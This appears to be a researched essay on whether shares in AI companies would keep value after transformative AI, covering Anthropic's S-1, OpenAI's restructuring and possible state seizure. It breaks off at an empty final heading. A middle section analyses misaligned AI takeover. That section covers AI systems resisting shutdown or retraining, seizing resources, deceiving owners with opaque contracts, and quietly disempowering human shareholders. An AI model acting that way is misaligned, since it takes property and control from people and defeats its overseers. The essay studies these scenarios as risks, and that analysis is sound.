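# Would shares in AI companies stay valuable and usable after a transition to advanced AI?

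## What would a share in an AI company have to survive to be useful to an altruist?

AI equity means shares, or rights to shares, in companies that build advanced AI or supply its main inputs, such as chips. Some altruists hold it because they expect these companies to become far more valuable if AI transforms the economy, and they plan to give the gains away. Others hold it because they founded or worked for one of the companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has seven co-founders. Each owns about 240 million of its shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. At $83 a share, the price at which Anthropic (2026) sold stock to the public that November, the pledges are worth roughly $110 billion. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls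 the maker of ChatGPT, had a stake worth about $130 billion in October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*.

Most of the hoped-for gains would come after a transition, the period in which AI goes from assisting human work to doing most of it, with the political changes that follow. A share could multiply in price over that period and still do nothing for its owner's cause. Whether it helps depends on the rights the share gives its owner, and on many conditions those rights don't cover.

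### What a shareholder owns

A share is a residual claim, meaning a proportional claim on whatever remains after the company pays its staff, suppliers, lenders and taxes. Shareholders can receive that money when the board declares a dividend, the company buys back its stock, someone buys the whole company, or the company winds up and distributes what is left after its debts. Otherwise, a shareholder has to sell to someone else, who pays in the hope of receiving later payouts or reselling the share. Most shares also carry a vote on directors and on large decisions such as mergers. Shareholders are not liable for the company's debts, so they can lose only what they paid for their shares.

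A shareholder in an AI company has an entry in a register and the right to ask a court to make the company respect that entry. The shareholder does not own the company's chips or models and has no right to use them. The board decides whether to pay a dividend and may never pay one. The shareholder's claim works because companies obey courts, and because governments make them do so if they refuse.

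### Five conditions

For the holding to be of use to an altruist, five things have to go right, in this order:

1. The company captures value. Some of the wealth that AI creates stays with this company after competitors, customers, suppliers and governments have taken their part.
2. The claim is honoured. The company and the courts still recognise the holder's right to a share of that value.
3. The holder can sell the shares or draw an income from them.
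4. There is something worth buying, in the sense that more money would still advance the holder's cause.
5. The money arrives in time, before other people or events have settled the matter the holder wanted to affect.

A shareholder's claim is intact if they still have a recognised right to a share of the company's value and someone enforces it. The claim is usable if they can turn it into goods, work or influence for their chosen ends in time to matter. The marginal value of money is how much good one more unit of altruistic spending does in a given outcome. A claim can be intact but unusable, and even a usable claim can be close to worthless to an altruist if the marginal value of money has collapsed.

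Suppose a donor buys 1,000 shares for $83,000, planning to use the proceeds for independent safety tests of AI models. The shares rise fiftyfold to $4.15 million, and the donor still legally owns them. Then, during a political crisis, the exchange suspends trading for two years, and the company pays no dividend. By the time trading resumes, governments have decided which AI systems to trust with which tasks, and AI systems do the testing for almost nothing. The donor can now sell at the full price, but the safety tests no longer need the money.

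Because each condition matters only if the earlier ones hold, the chance that a holding turns out useful is a product:

P(useful) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Here each p is the chance that a condition holds given that the ones before it did. If every p were 80%, the product would be about 33%, and if every p were 95%, it would be about 77%. These numbers are illustrative, and the formula doesn't measure how much good the money does if every condition holds. Whatever makes an AI company enormously valuable may also strain courts and stock exchanges, or make charity less necessary, so the later probabilities may be lowest in the futures where the share price is highest. A single average over all futures would miss that, which is why it helps to consider different outcomes separately.

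People already disagree in public about the last two conditions. *$1 billion is not enough*, an essay on the OpenAI Foundation's spending, urges the Foundation to spend tens of billions of dollars a year. Part of the case is that if OpenAI builds much more powerful AI, the Foundation will become far richer, but its giving will matter less because the world will be richer too. A reader objected in the essay's discussion that a grantee who could choose between $100 today and $10,000 in six years would often take the $10,000, and that a foundation which spends early might squander humanity's endowment. This objection considers the size of the sum but not how much good a given sum can do, which is the essay's concern. Waiting does more good in this example only if the good done per dollar falls by less than a factor of one hundred over the six years. Nobody in the exchange shows whether it would.

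### Four outcomes, and two reasons for holding

In a misaligned takeover, AI systems with goals their makers did not intend gain decisive power over humans, and it is doubtful that anyone would be left to enforce a shareholder's claim. State capture here means that control of advanced AI passes to a government, or to a small group that uses AI to rule. The AI may then be immensely productive, but the new rulers may decide whose claims count and might seize the shares outright. In benign multipolar growth, which most investors probably have in mind, many companies and countries have advanced AI, none dominates, and existing law broadly continues. Competition may still reduce profits, and extra money may do less good in a rich world. In value lock-in, values or institutions become fixed so firmly that later generations cannot change them. This mainly affects when money is useful, because money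 that arrives after lock-in cannot influence what has been fixed.

These outcomes can overlap, and one can lead to another. Ten years of benign multipolar growth might end in state capture, and the government that captured AI might then lock in its own values permanently. AI systems that had taken control could leave markets running for a while if markets were useful to them. Companies and states might peacefully settle on permanent institutions, with every share still trading. Anyone who assigns probabilities to the four outcomes therefore has to specify a date and allow for overlap.

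Altruists who deliberately hold AI equity tend to give one of two opposite reasons. Mission hedging means holding assets that gain value when the problem they work on gets worse, so that they have more money when it is most needed. Mission leverage means holding assets that gain value when the problem gets better, because they think money does more good then. The same share can be a hedge for a donor who thinks fast AI progress makes disaster more likely and leverage for one who thinks a thriving AI industry opens up better chances to do good.

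### OpenAI's warning to its early investors

OpenAI once included the doubt about money in its legal paperwork. It created a company, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money while the original nonprofit kept control (OpenAI 2019). First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected lower multiples for later rounds. Anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. Investors and employees signed agreements that put the company's charter ahead of their financial interests, even if they lost their whole stake. Only board members with no stake could vote on payouts. OpenAI was also willing to merge with another organisation that shared its values, and to pay investors little or nothing, if that would prevent a race.

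OpenAI then wrote a blunter warning into the operating agreement of a later subsidiary, OpenAI Global, LLC. It warned that investors might lose their capital, and that the company might never make a profit, had no duty to make one, and could put all its cash back into research. OpenAI advised investors to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". OpenAI's charter defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to altruists, the nonprofit-law scholar Rose Chan Loui noted that Microsoft, which invested in this subsidiary, had only an interest in the profits, although OpenAI's website had for a time called it a minority owner.

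Most of that warning is an extreme version of what any start-up tells its backers. The remark about money is different because it concerns what the proceeds could buy, so it would apply even if the company captured the value and honoured the investor's claim. Returns were also capped. An early investor who put in $1 million could get at most $100 million, however large the company grew, so a capped stake would pay the smallest share of the wealth created in the futures where AI changed the world most. That was not obviously a loss for an altruist, because the excess went to a nonprofit whose stated purpose was to benefit humanity.

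OpenAI replaced this structure on October 28, 2025, when it completed a recapitalisation that turned the for-profit business into OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, whose directors must pursue a stated public purpose alongside profit. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the caps are gone and that Microsoft, the venture capital firms, the employees and the Foundation all hold regular equity that grows in proportion to the company's value. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued at the time that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares.

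Holders of the new stock still do not always come first. Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026), from a campaign that opposed the restructuring, points out that OpenAI's directors are not allowed to consider stockholders' financial interests when they make decisions about safety and security. A committee of the nonprofit's board can also, at least on paper, halt the release of a model. The campaign still calls the restructuring a major loss for the public. For shareholders, the move to ordinary stock removed a cap on their claim and made it much more like a share in any other company, but no change in corporate form could settle what money would be good for after AGI.

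### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, is the most detailed public account so far of what investors in an advanced AI company do and do not get. It describes five classes of common stock.

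| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors and the co-founders, among others | One per share, at most 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |
| F | One share, in a company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| T | One share, in the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | None |
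| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

The public can buy only Class A shares, which carry a full economic claim but almost no say. Lichtenberg quotes Anthropic as saying that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a stockholder vote. New share issues do not dilute Class F, and the founders keep its 50.1% even if they give away nearly all their other stock. Other stockholders could gain influence in two ways. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote Class F, its votes follow the split among Class A holders. Class F also disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in their joint company.

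The Long-Term Benefit Trust is run by trustees who have no financial interest in Anthropic. Its single share lets it choose and remove most of the directors, with no expiry date. Its chair, Neil Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and its other members include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the filing gives the trustees no authority over strategy or daily business, so they influence the company mainly through the directors they pick. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. These terms were still in place just before the listing, in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration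 Statement* (2026).

An altruist might welcome some of this. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. They can therefore give up profit for safety. But the same terms mean that an outsider cannot count on Class A shares to steer the company. Any use an altruist gets from the shares will almost certainly come from the money they fetch.

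Shareholders with weak voting rights have not usually earned lower returns. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that since 1980, technology companies that listed with more than one class of stock have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. This is probably in part because the companies investors most want to own can dictate their terms. But the figures come from decades in which courts, exchanges and regulators worked much as usual, so they are little guide to how minority shareholders would fare if those institutions came under strain.

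The money also looks unlikely to come as income. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's IPO filing confirms no dividends for investors* (2026), relaying a post by the prediction market Kalshi, reports that Anthropic does not plan to pay dividends in the near term, and one of Mowshowitz's headings on the filing reads "There Will Be No Dividends". This is normal for a fast-growing company, but for now a holder who wants to fund anything with the shares has to sell them. That requires a working market and a buyer who still believes the company will eventually pay its shareholders. If investors came to expect that nobody would honour such claims after the transition, the share price would fall before the transition happened.

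A company must also pay many others before its shareholders. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $750 billion, and Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion. Some of the contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so the lower figure equals about eleven years of revenue at that rate. But revenue grew by 45% in that quarter, and Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand and positive cash flow for the first half of the year. Anthropic could still capture value, but the commitments show how a great deal of it could go to the owners of chips and data centres instead, even if demand for AI is as high as investors hope.

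Anthropic also warned investors that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI, without proper safeguards, could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). This warning drew most of the headlines. The risk factors take up about a third of the filing, at some 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Mills called them the wildest in the history of such offerings. Mowshowitz, by contrast, complained that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger to sound like a normal company. Both can be right, since most of those pages deal with competition, contracts and regulation.

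The warning is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks disaster is. Lawyers draft risk factors partly to protect a company from later suits by investors, so they may include a risk of almost any probability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has elsewhere put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. That range gives even an investor who accepts it little reason to prefer government bonds to Anthropic shares, because the bonds would also be worthless if humanity were destroyed. It is a stronger reason to spend sooner, whatever the investor holds.

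Smaller disasters could hurt shareholders in particular. Nolan lists possible nationalisation among the political risks, and also quotes Anthropic's warning that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover. The company would then have to meet the claims from its own assets, and if it became insolvent, the injured parties and other creditors would be paid before shareholders. An accident far short of a takeover could therefore make the shares worthless even if the courts still worked properly.

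## Would shareholders keep anything if AI systems escaped human control?

Courts survive when an AI company goes bankrupt and its shareholders lose their money, but they might not survive a misaligned AI takeover. The AI systems in power could also ignore any courts that remained. Shares would keep their value only if those systems had their own reasons to honour them. That depends mostly on how many such systems there are and what humans still have that the systems want.

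### One AI system in control

The pessimistic case assumes that property rests on force. People keep what they own because they, or a state acting for them, can stop others from taking it. A board can dismiss a chief executive because the company's bank will stop accepting that person's instructions, the staff will stop following them, and the police will come if necessary. If one AI system runs the bank, does the staff's work and can defeat the police, nobody is left to enforce the board's vote or a shareholder's entry in the register.

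What shareholders kept would depend partly on the system's goals, since "misaligned" covers a wide range of them. But a system with almost any goal would have reason to take chips, energy and land, both to use them and because humans might otherwise use them to build a rival. A system with some regard for humans might well feed and house them, but it is less clear why it would give more to people who had owned more shares.

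Respect for contracts would not protect shareholders much if the system were far better than humans at writing and negotiating them. It could offer shareholders a swap whose real terms no human lawyer could understand, or advise thousands of trusting owners to sell at the wrong moment. It might also get their property without deceiving anyone. If it controlled the supply of medicine, it could lawfully ask for everything a sick customer owned. Human courts have doctrines against such one-sided bargains, but a court can apply them only if it has power over the stronger party.

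Even Guive Assadi, whose *The case for AI property rights* takes about the most optimistic view of human property after AI, accepts most of this for a lone system. He grants that a system able to kill everyone and build whatever it needed by itself would have no practical reason to leave anyone's property alone, but he doubts that such a system will arise. Much depends on r, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time the total research effort behind it doubles. If r is above 1, AI systems that improve their own software do so faster and faster. If r is below 1, the gains taper off.

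Based on recent history, Assadi thinks r is about as likely as not to exceed 1, but chips and training data were also growing during those years. The supply of chips would hardly change during a sudden burst of self-improvement, so he puts the chance of such a burst at 5–10%. That figure is a personal guess from around January 2026, and he calls the underlying estimates of r extremely noisy.

### Many AI systems, and humans with something to sell

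If many AI systems share power, each has to consider what the others will do, and peace with humans may pay. The most detailed argument for this comes from a law professor and a philosopher, Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They begin with present law, under which AI systems are the property of the companies that make them. A company that finds its system pursuing the wrong goals will want to switch it off or retrain it, and a capable system would have reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither attacked. Their illustrative payoffs are the same for humans and AI systems:

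| A side's own choice | If the other side attacks | If the other side holds back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Hold back | 0 | 3,000 |

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, so that humans and AI systems can make many small deals that courts can enforce. A treaty against attacking would not work, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. In a small deal, an AI system might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. In their model, each deal earns each side 3 points and leaves both able to trade again, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 deals, each side has more than the 5,000 points it could have won by attacking a peaceful opponent.

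Even in this model, trade does not remove the danger entirely. A side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading, so mutual attack remains stable if trust fails. Peace also depends on how long trade is expected to last. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which gives later gains less weight, and say that including it would generally just raise the number of deals required. But if each deal counts for a constant fraction d of the one before, the total value of trading forever is 3/(1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. Suppose an AI system expects a 0.1% chance, after each deal, that humans will have nothing more to sell. Trade is then worth 3,000 to it, so attacking is the better choice. The exact threshold depends on invented payoffs, but a modest chance that humans will become useless to an AI system can make attacking the better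 choice well before that happens.

Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme fails in the long run unless human labour stays valuable to AI systems. They think it might, because of comparative advantage. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300 to do them, because her half hour is worth $500. An AI system could likewise be better than humans at everything and still hire people to maintain its servers, if doing the work itself would use up computing time that it valued more.

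Whether an escaped AI system would gain from hiring humans depends on what it is short of. Humans do not need advanced chips to live, so a system short of chips gains by hiring humans. But humans do need energy, so a system short of energy would do better to maintain its own servers and, as Salib and Goldstein put it, "let humans starve in the dark".

A technician has work to offer AI systems for as long as the technician's comparative advantage lasts. A shareholder who lives off investments has only those investments to offer, and Salib and Goldstein say that trade in resources keeps the peace only until the resources have changed hands. They also reject a milder reform, a bare right for AI systems not to be deleted or retrained, partly because it is a pure transfer from humans to AI systems. Humans would give something up and gain little, so AI systems would doubt that humans would keep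 the promise. By the same reasoning, once a company's data centres are built and AI systems do all its work, a dividend is a transfer from AI systems to human owners, and the AI systems have a continuing reason to stop paying it.

### Humans with nothing to sell

In Assadi's version, humans can live entirely off what they own, even if AI systems don't want them as workers. AI systems spare them because taking their property would make every other owner less secure. He points out that the non-federal property in Alaska is worth roughly $1 trillion, and that the other 49 states have enough votes to strip Alaskans of their rights and enough soldiers to win the war that might follow. In his view, they refrain mainly because a country that did this to Alaskans might do it to anyone, and people who expect to lose what they build stop building. Assadi recommends the economist Robin Hanson's 2009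 piece "Prefer Law to Values", whose title expresses a related preference.

His main historical evidence is War Communism, the Bolsheviks' attempt between 1918 and 1921 to nationalise industry, requisition food and end private trade. In *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, he told Daniel Filan that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. A civil war was under way, so the policy cannot account for all of the decline. The comparison is also flawed because the Bolsheviks took from people who were running factories and growing grain, whereas Assadi's rentiers produce nothing. AI systems could take everything the rentiers own without discouraging any productive workers, unless the AI systems concluded that they might be expropriated next.

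Assadi thinks shareholders would keep some property even if AI systems escaped human control. He imagines weak, medium and strong AI systems working side by side. The weak ones still earn wages, but better systems will eventually replace them, leaving them idle owners like humans. They therefore have reason to oppose any rule that lets idle owners lose their property. The strongest systems might not fear losing their own property, but they would still employ and trade with the others, who might strike or demand higher pay if they saw humans lose theirs.

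Filan doubted that the strong systems would care so much. They could seize the weaker systems' computers too and run copies of themselves on them, which human conquerors could not do. Assadi replied that the weaker systems could threaten to destroy the computers first, and that an economy may always need small, cheap systems for simple jobs. Both replies could be right, but human property would then depend on whether the weaker systems can credibly threaten sabotage, and nobody has evidence on that yet.

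AI systems might also find a way to treat humans as a separate class. Property law has survived the loss of whole categories of property before. Assadi tells Filan that under his scheme humans could own anything except the AI systems, and he compares this to the end of slave ownership. Abolition rightly ended the slaveholders' claims, but the law went on protecting land and factories. AI systems could adopt an equally clear rule that cancels the claims of biological humans and keeps all others. Obsolete AI systems would keep their property under that rule unless someone later widened it.

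Assadi answers that a split between humans and AI systems is only one of many possible splits, and that coalitions of both seem at least as natural if the two have spent decades in the same businesses. He adds that denying AI systems any rights would be the surest way to make them see humans as the other side. His argument is plausible for the early years, when humans and AI systems would use the same banks and exchanges and seizing human property might damage everyone's accounts. Over time, though, AI systems could build their own institutions and separate their property from that of humans.

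Filan noted that people kill pigs even though sparing weaker creatures might set a useful precedent for how AI systems treat humans. Assadi said that pigs do not respect anyone's rights in return, and that most people have never thought about the precedent, whereas AI systems will know that more capable systems are coming.

Filan also worried that one AI system might seize human property even if doing so is a mistake for every system, and that the others would then have less reason to hold back. For illustration, he supposed that each system had a 0.5% chance of trying. With 200 systems acting independently, the chance that at least one tries is about 63%. Assadi found this somewhat concerning and hoped that AI systems would police one another. They would have a motive to stop thefts from themselves, but whether they would also stop thefts from humans is disputed.

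### What AI rights would cost shareholders

Even if these proposals worked, they would take some value from holders of AI equity. Much of an AI company's expected profit comes from selling the work of systems it owns. If the systems could own property and refuse to work without pay, they would receive part of that income.

Assadi suggests that companies could train AI systems to hand over their wages willingly, or that the law could give a company a stake of less than 100% in each system it makes. Filan found a tax of around 10% more plausible than voluntary payment, because a company that could train its systems to give away their wages could probably train them to do whatever it liked, and would then have little need of the scheme. If the company's whole income came from its systems' work, a 10% levy would leave its shareholders with a tenth of the revenue they had expected. Owners of land,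 power stations or chip factories would get the same protection without giving up that income, so the burden would fall very unevenly within AI equity.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers and writes about the field, expects AI systems to outcompete humans at every kind of work. In the first post of the series *Classical Liberal AGI*, he argues that humanity's whole stake in the future therefore depends on present laws, contracts and property rights surviving. Even if the S&P 500 rose a thousandfold, he thinks, people's shares in it would be worthless unless AI systems found it in their interest to stay inside the legal system. He thinks humans will have to give them a stake in that system by letting them work, keeping taxes and regulation bearable, honouring contracts with them and respecting their wellbeing.

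Patel's case relies heavily on humans owning the computers, factories and capital at the start, and on the first AI systems still needing human labour. He says an AI system could in theory build its own civilisation in the desert, but it would grow faster by leasing car factories and buying electricity from humans, and systems that cooperated would outcompete any that left. This is a good reason to expect early cooperation, but it weakens as the cooperating systems use their earnings to build their own factories.

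For the later period, Patel draws a comparison with pensions. Americans with six-figure incomes give roughly 20% of their pay to older people they have never met, because paying is easier than emigrating or breaking the law. But retirees can vote and most workers expect to be old one day, whereas AI systems may not expect to age or to answer to human voters. Obsolescence, which Assadi raises, would be something like old age for them, though he is wary of relying on the comparison because humans have special norms about the old.

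### Owners on paper

Humans could also lose control without any attack or confiscation, a process some researchers call gradual disempowerment. Patel had argued that old institutions can govern very powerful new organisations, citing the American government's hold over Apple. A reader of his post raised gradual disempowerment as an objection. Governments have always depended on human work, which still earns a large share of national income, the reader argued, and a state that no longer needed its people might stop serving them. The reader could think of few or no groups that had kept their political power after losing their economic power, and cited the European aristocracy as one that lost both.

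Unlike workers, shareholders would still own the companies that produced the wealth, but they would rely on the state to enforce their claims against those companies. By then, the companies would be the state's main source of revenue and might run much of its administration. The essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* argues that ownership would not keep humans in charge by default in a competitive AI economy, even if they owned all the capital at the start and no upheaval followed. Another essay, *Dos Capital*, lists the assumptions behind predictions that today's investors will end up owning galaxies. One is that humans will keep making essentially rational investment decisions when AI systems can outthink them.

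Suppose a charitable fund holds 1% of an AI company. Every year the directors, following AI advisers whose work they cannot check, increase the number of shares by 10% and give the new ones to AI-run suppliers for services that add nothing. The fund owns 0.39% of the company after ten years and less than 0.06% after thirty, even though the share register records its holding accurately throughout. A human court might call this a breach of the directors' duties, but it would first need to understand the transactions, and by then it might be using similar advisers. Holders of Anthropic's Class A shares would notice little difference while something like this happened, because they already have almost no say over the company and cannot expect dividends soon.

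The human share of wealth could shrink without any misconduct. Assadi expects AI systems to end up with most property almost whatever humans do, because the systems will earn more and invest what they earn. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader asked whether AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. One of the paper's two authors replied that much depends on whether humans stay relatively good at producing something, and also mentioned cost disease, the tendency of slow-improving work to take up more of the economy as everything else gets cheaper. Cost disease could help people who sell their labour, but it does little for someone who only owns shares.

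A smaller fraction of a much larger economy can still be a lot of money. The absolute amount matters to a donor who wants to buy medicine, but the fraction probably matters more to one who wants to influence how AI systems behave, because that donor would be bidding against AI systems whose wealth has grown faster.

### Keeping a small share

Shareholders might keep some of their property even if AI systems didn't fully respect property rights. Assadi points out that conquerors have seldom taken everything. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands under British rule and lost them only in 1948, and the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility. He considers the 19th-century colonisation of Tasmania the most plausible case in which total expropriation served the conquerors' interests. The Tasmanians had no government that could negotiate, the gap in technology was enormous, and the two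 sides had never shared a legal system. Assadi expects humans and AI systems to share a legal system for a long time before the gap between them grows that wide.

Assadi's history suggests that humans could still lose much of their property. Thomas Jefferson pressed tribes such as the Cherokees to take up modern farming, which Assadi says needed perhaps a tenth of their land, and sought to obtain the rest through half-forced sales. Assadi thinks this policy was economically rational, though he doesn't call it just. He faults Andrew Jackson for later breaking the agreements and seizing the land, which made other tribes less willing to negotiate. If AI systems reasoned as Jefferson did, they would leave humans enough to live on and take most of the rest through pressured but formally legal deals. Assadi puts the risk of human extinction, enslavement or something similar at roughly 5–10% if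 AI systems receive property rights, and perhaps twice that if they do not, but these figures would not include a settlement like Jefferson's.

A settlement of that kind could still leave humans rich by present standards. If shares had risen a thousandfold in real terms, owners who kept 1% of them would have ten times what they started with. But whatever humans kept might not be divided in proportion to their shares. By Assadi's account, the Spanish ennobled the Aztec royals because it made Mexico easier to run. AI systems might likewise favour whichever humans were useful to them, or they might give everyone the same allowance because that was simpler. In that case, an altruist who had bought extra AI equity to prepare for this outcome would receive no more than someone who had bought none.

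## What happens to shareholders if a government or a small group takes control of AI?

A government, unlike an escaped AI system, already runs the courts that enforce shareholders' claims. It can use them to take all or part of a company, with or without paying the owners. A small group that ruled through AI would have the same options, with fewer people able to object. Shareholders might face a minority state stake, a compulsory purchase at the market price, rules or orders that remove the profit, seizure without payment, or a coup by insiders, listed roughly from least to most damaging to their claims.

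### A minority stake for the state

American politicians and AI companies are already discussing government stakes in AI companies. In early July 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had talked with the Trump administration about giving the government 5% of the company. That stake would have been worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's latest valuation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted every leading American lab to give the same percentage to a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays Alaskans a yearly dividend from oil wealth.

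President Trump said in June that such an arrangement "could be a beautiful thing", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026). But Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports that the talks were very preliminary and that a deal would probably need an act of Congress. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the idea looked more like a "political move" to please the administration than a way to share wealth.

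Existing shareholders would lose little. If OpenAI gave the government a 5% stake by issuing new shares for nothing, someone with 1,000 shares would still have 1,000, each with a claim to 95% of what it had before. Shareholders might also gain. The government put $8.9 billion into the chipmaker Intel, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026), and Intel's shares rose by nearly 400% in the following year. Other chip stocks were rising too, so this is weak evidence about the effect of state ownership.

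A state can also ask for powers unrelated to the size of its stake. The US government approved Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel on condition that it receive a "golden share", which carries special governance rights. Chinese state funds that invest in AI companies often get a say in decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). A golden share doesn't necessarily reduce dividends, but it could let a government block a decision that would have made the other shareholders richer.

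A government that owns part of an AI company also has a reason to let it grow. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. When OpenAI made its offer, the White House was still deciding when the company could release its most powerful models widely, so the government would have been regulating its own investment. Most shareholders would welcome that, but an altruist who planned to spend the proceeds on AI safety might find that the government's stake had both raised the share price and weakened regulation of the company.

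### A purchase the owners cannot refuse

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets the government take private property for public use if it pays "just compensation". Courts usually understand this as fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller when the property is taken. Porcaro (2026) points out in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* that the rule covers company stock as well as land and patents.

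A president who acted without Congress would probably end up in court. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. Porcaro expects shareholders to make the same argument, and also to dispute the price, since buyers of whole companies normally pay a premium. If a court found that the government had the authority, the taking would probably go ahead at roughly the market price.

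Suppose the government lawfully takes over a company and pays shareholders at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, which was Anthropic's target before its listing. An altruist who holds one thousandth of the company receives $1.4 billion. If the company's value then grows fiftyfold, the stake would have been worth $70 billion, so the altruist has missed out on $68.6 billion.

The market price already includes some chance of such growth, so the average investor has not been cheated. Investors lose if they thought the chance was higher than others did, which is the usual reason for an altruist to hold AI equity. If this altruist put the chance of fiftyfold growth at 10% and expected the stake to be worth nothing otherwise, its expected value was $7 billion by the altruist's own estimate, five times what the government paid. The altruist could reinvest in another AI company, but the government has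 probably taken the leader and could take the next one too. But $1.4 billion in cash, while courts and banks still work, may suit someone who wanted to spend early anyway.

Porcaro mainly argues that the government might not have to buy a whole company to control it. He imagines a company with 100 million shares at $2 each. Taking all of them would cost $200 million, but taking 51% would cost $102 million and give the government the same power to replace the board. He suggests that at Anthropic the government might seize only two shares, Class F and Class T, which carry nearly all the voting power that matters but no claim on the company's wealth. The government would probably owe some compensation, since control of Anthropic is worth something, but it could be far less than $1.4 trillion. He thinks other AI companies with lopsided voting structures have a similar weakness.

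Holders of ordinary Anthropic stock would then receive no compensation, because the government would not have taken their shares. They could argue that it had effectively taken them by destroying their value. Porcaro thinks this argument would be easier to win if the government shut the company down than if it kept the business running much as before. He also thinks their case is weaker because Anthropic warned investors in its own documents that the trust holding Class T might act against their financial interests.

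The discount is plausible because American courts generally give more weight to what an owner lost than to what the government gained, and the owners of these two shares have no profits to lose. But Porcaro himself calls the approach fairly novel, expects judges to be sceptical and doubts that it will happen soon. Engineers might also leave, and the government would then control a less valuable company.

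This cheap seizure could leave an ordinary shareholder better or worse off than full compensation would. If the government wanted tax revenue, it might run Anthropic for profit, and the shareholder would keep a claim to the fiftyfold growth instead of losing that claim in a full purchase. If the government wanted weapons, or wanted to stop the research, the shareholder would still own shares, but the company might never pay its shareholders anything.

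### Rules and orders that remove the profit

A government can get much of what it wants from an AI company without owning any of it. It can delay a new model or tell the company whom to serve and at what price. American courts seldom treat a rule that only lowers profits as a taking of property, so shareholders usually get no compensation. The government can also tax the company. Critics of the OpenAI proposal suggested a levy on AI companies' pre-tax income or on every token, the small units of text that models process. A 50% tax on profits would reduce a shareholder's eventual dividends as much as giving the government half of the shares, but it wouldn't change who owns the shares.

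In a crisis, a government could compel companies to do much more than this. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025), a forecast written as a story by a former OpenAI researcher and four co-authors, describes a leading American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are a few months behind. In one of the story's two endings, the president uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry for national defence, to shut down the advanced AI projects of the next five American companies. Those companies have to sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing rises from 20% to 50%.

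The five companies' leaders agree to support this "soft nationalization" in return for concessions, including places in the combined project. A real president might struggle to use the act this broadly, but nobody in the story has much reason to challenge it in court. The shareholders get no places in the project, and although they presumably keep a claim on whatever OpenBrain pays for the computers, their companies no longer help build the most advanced AI.

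Owning a little of every AI company may not fully protect an investor from this. In the story, someone with equal stakes in all six companies would hold five that had lost their main prospect and one that was worth $10 trillion a few months later. The return could still be excellent, but it would depend on which company the president chose and how long the government then let that company keep its profits.

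### Seizure without payment

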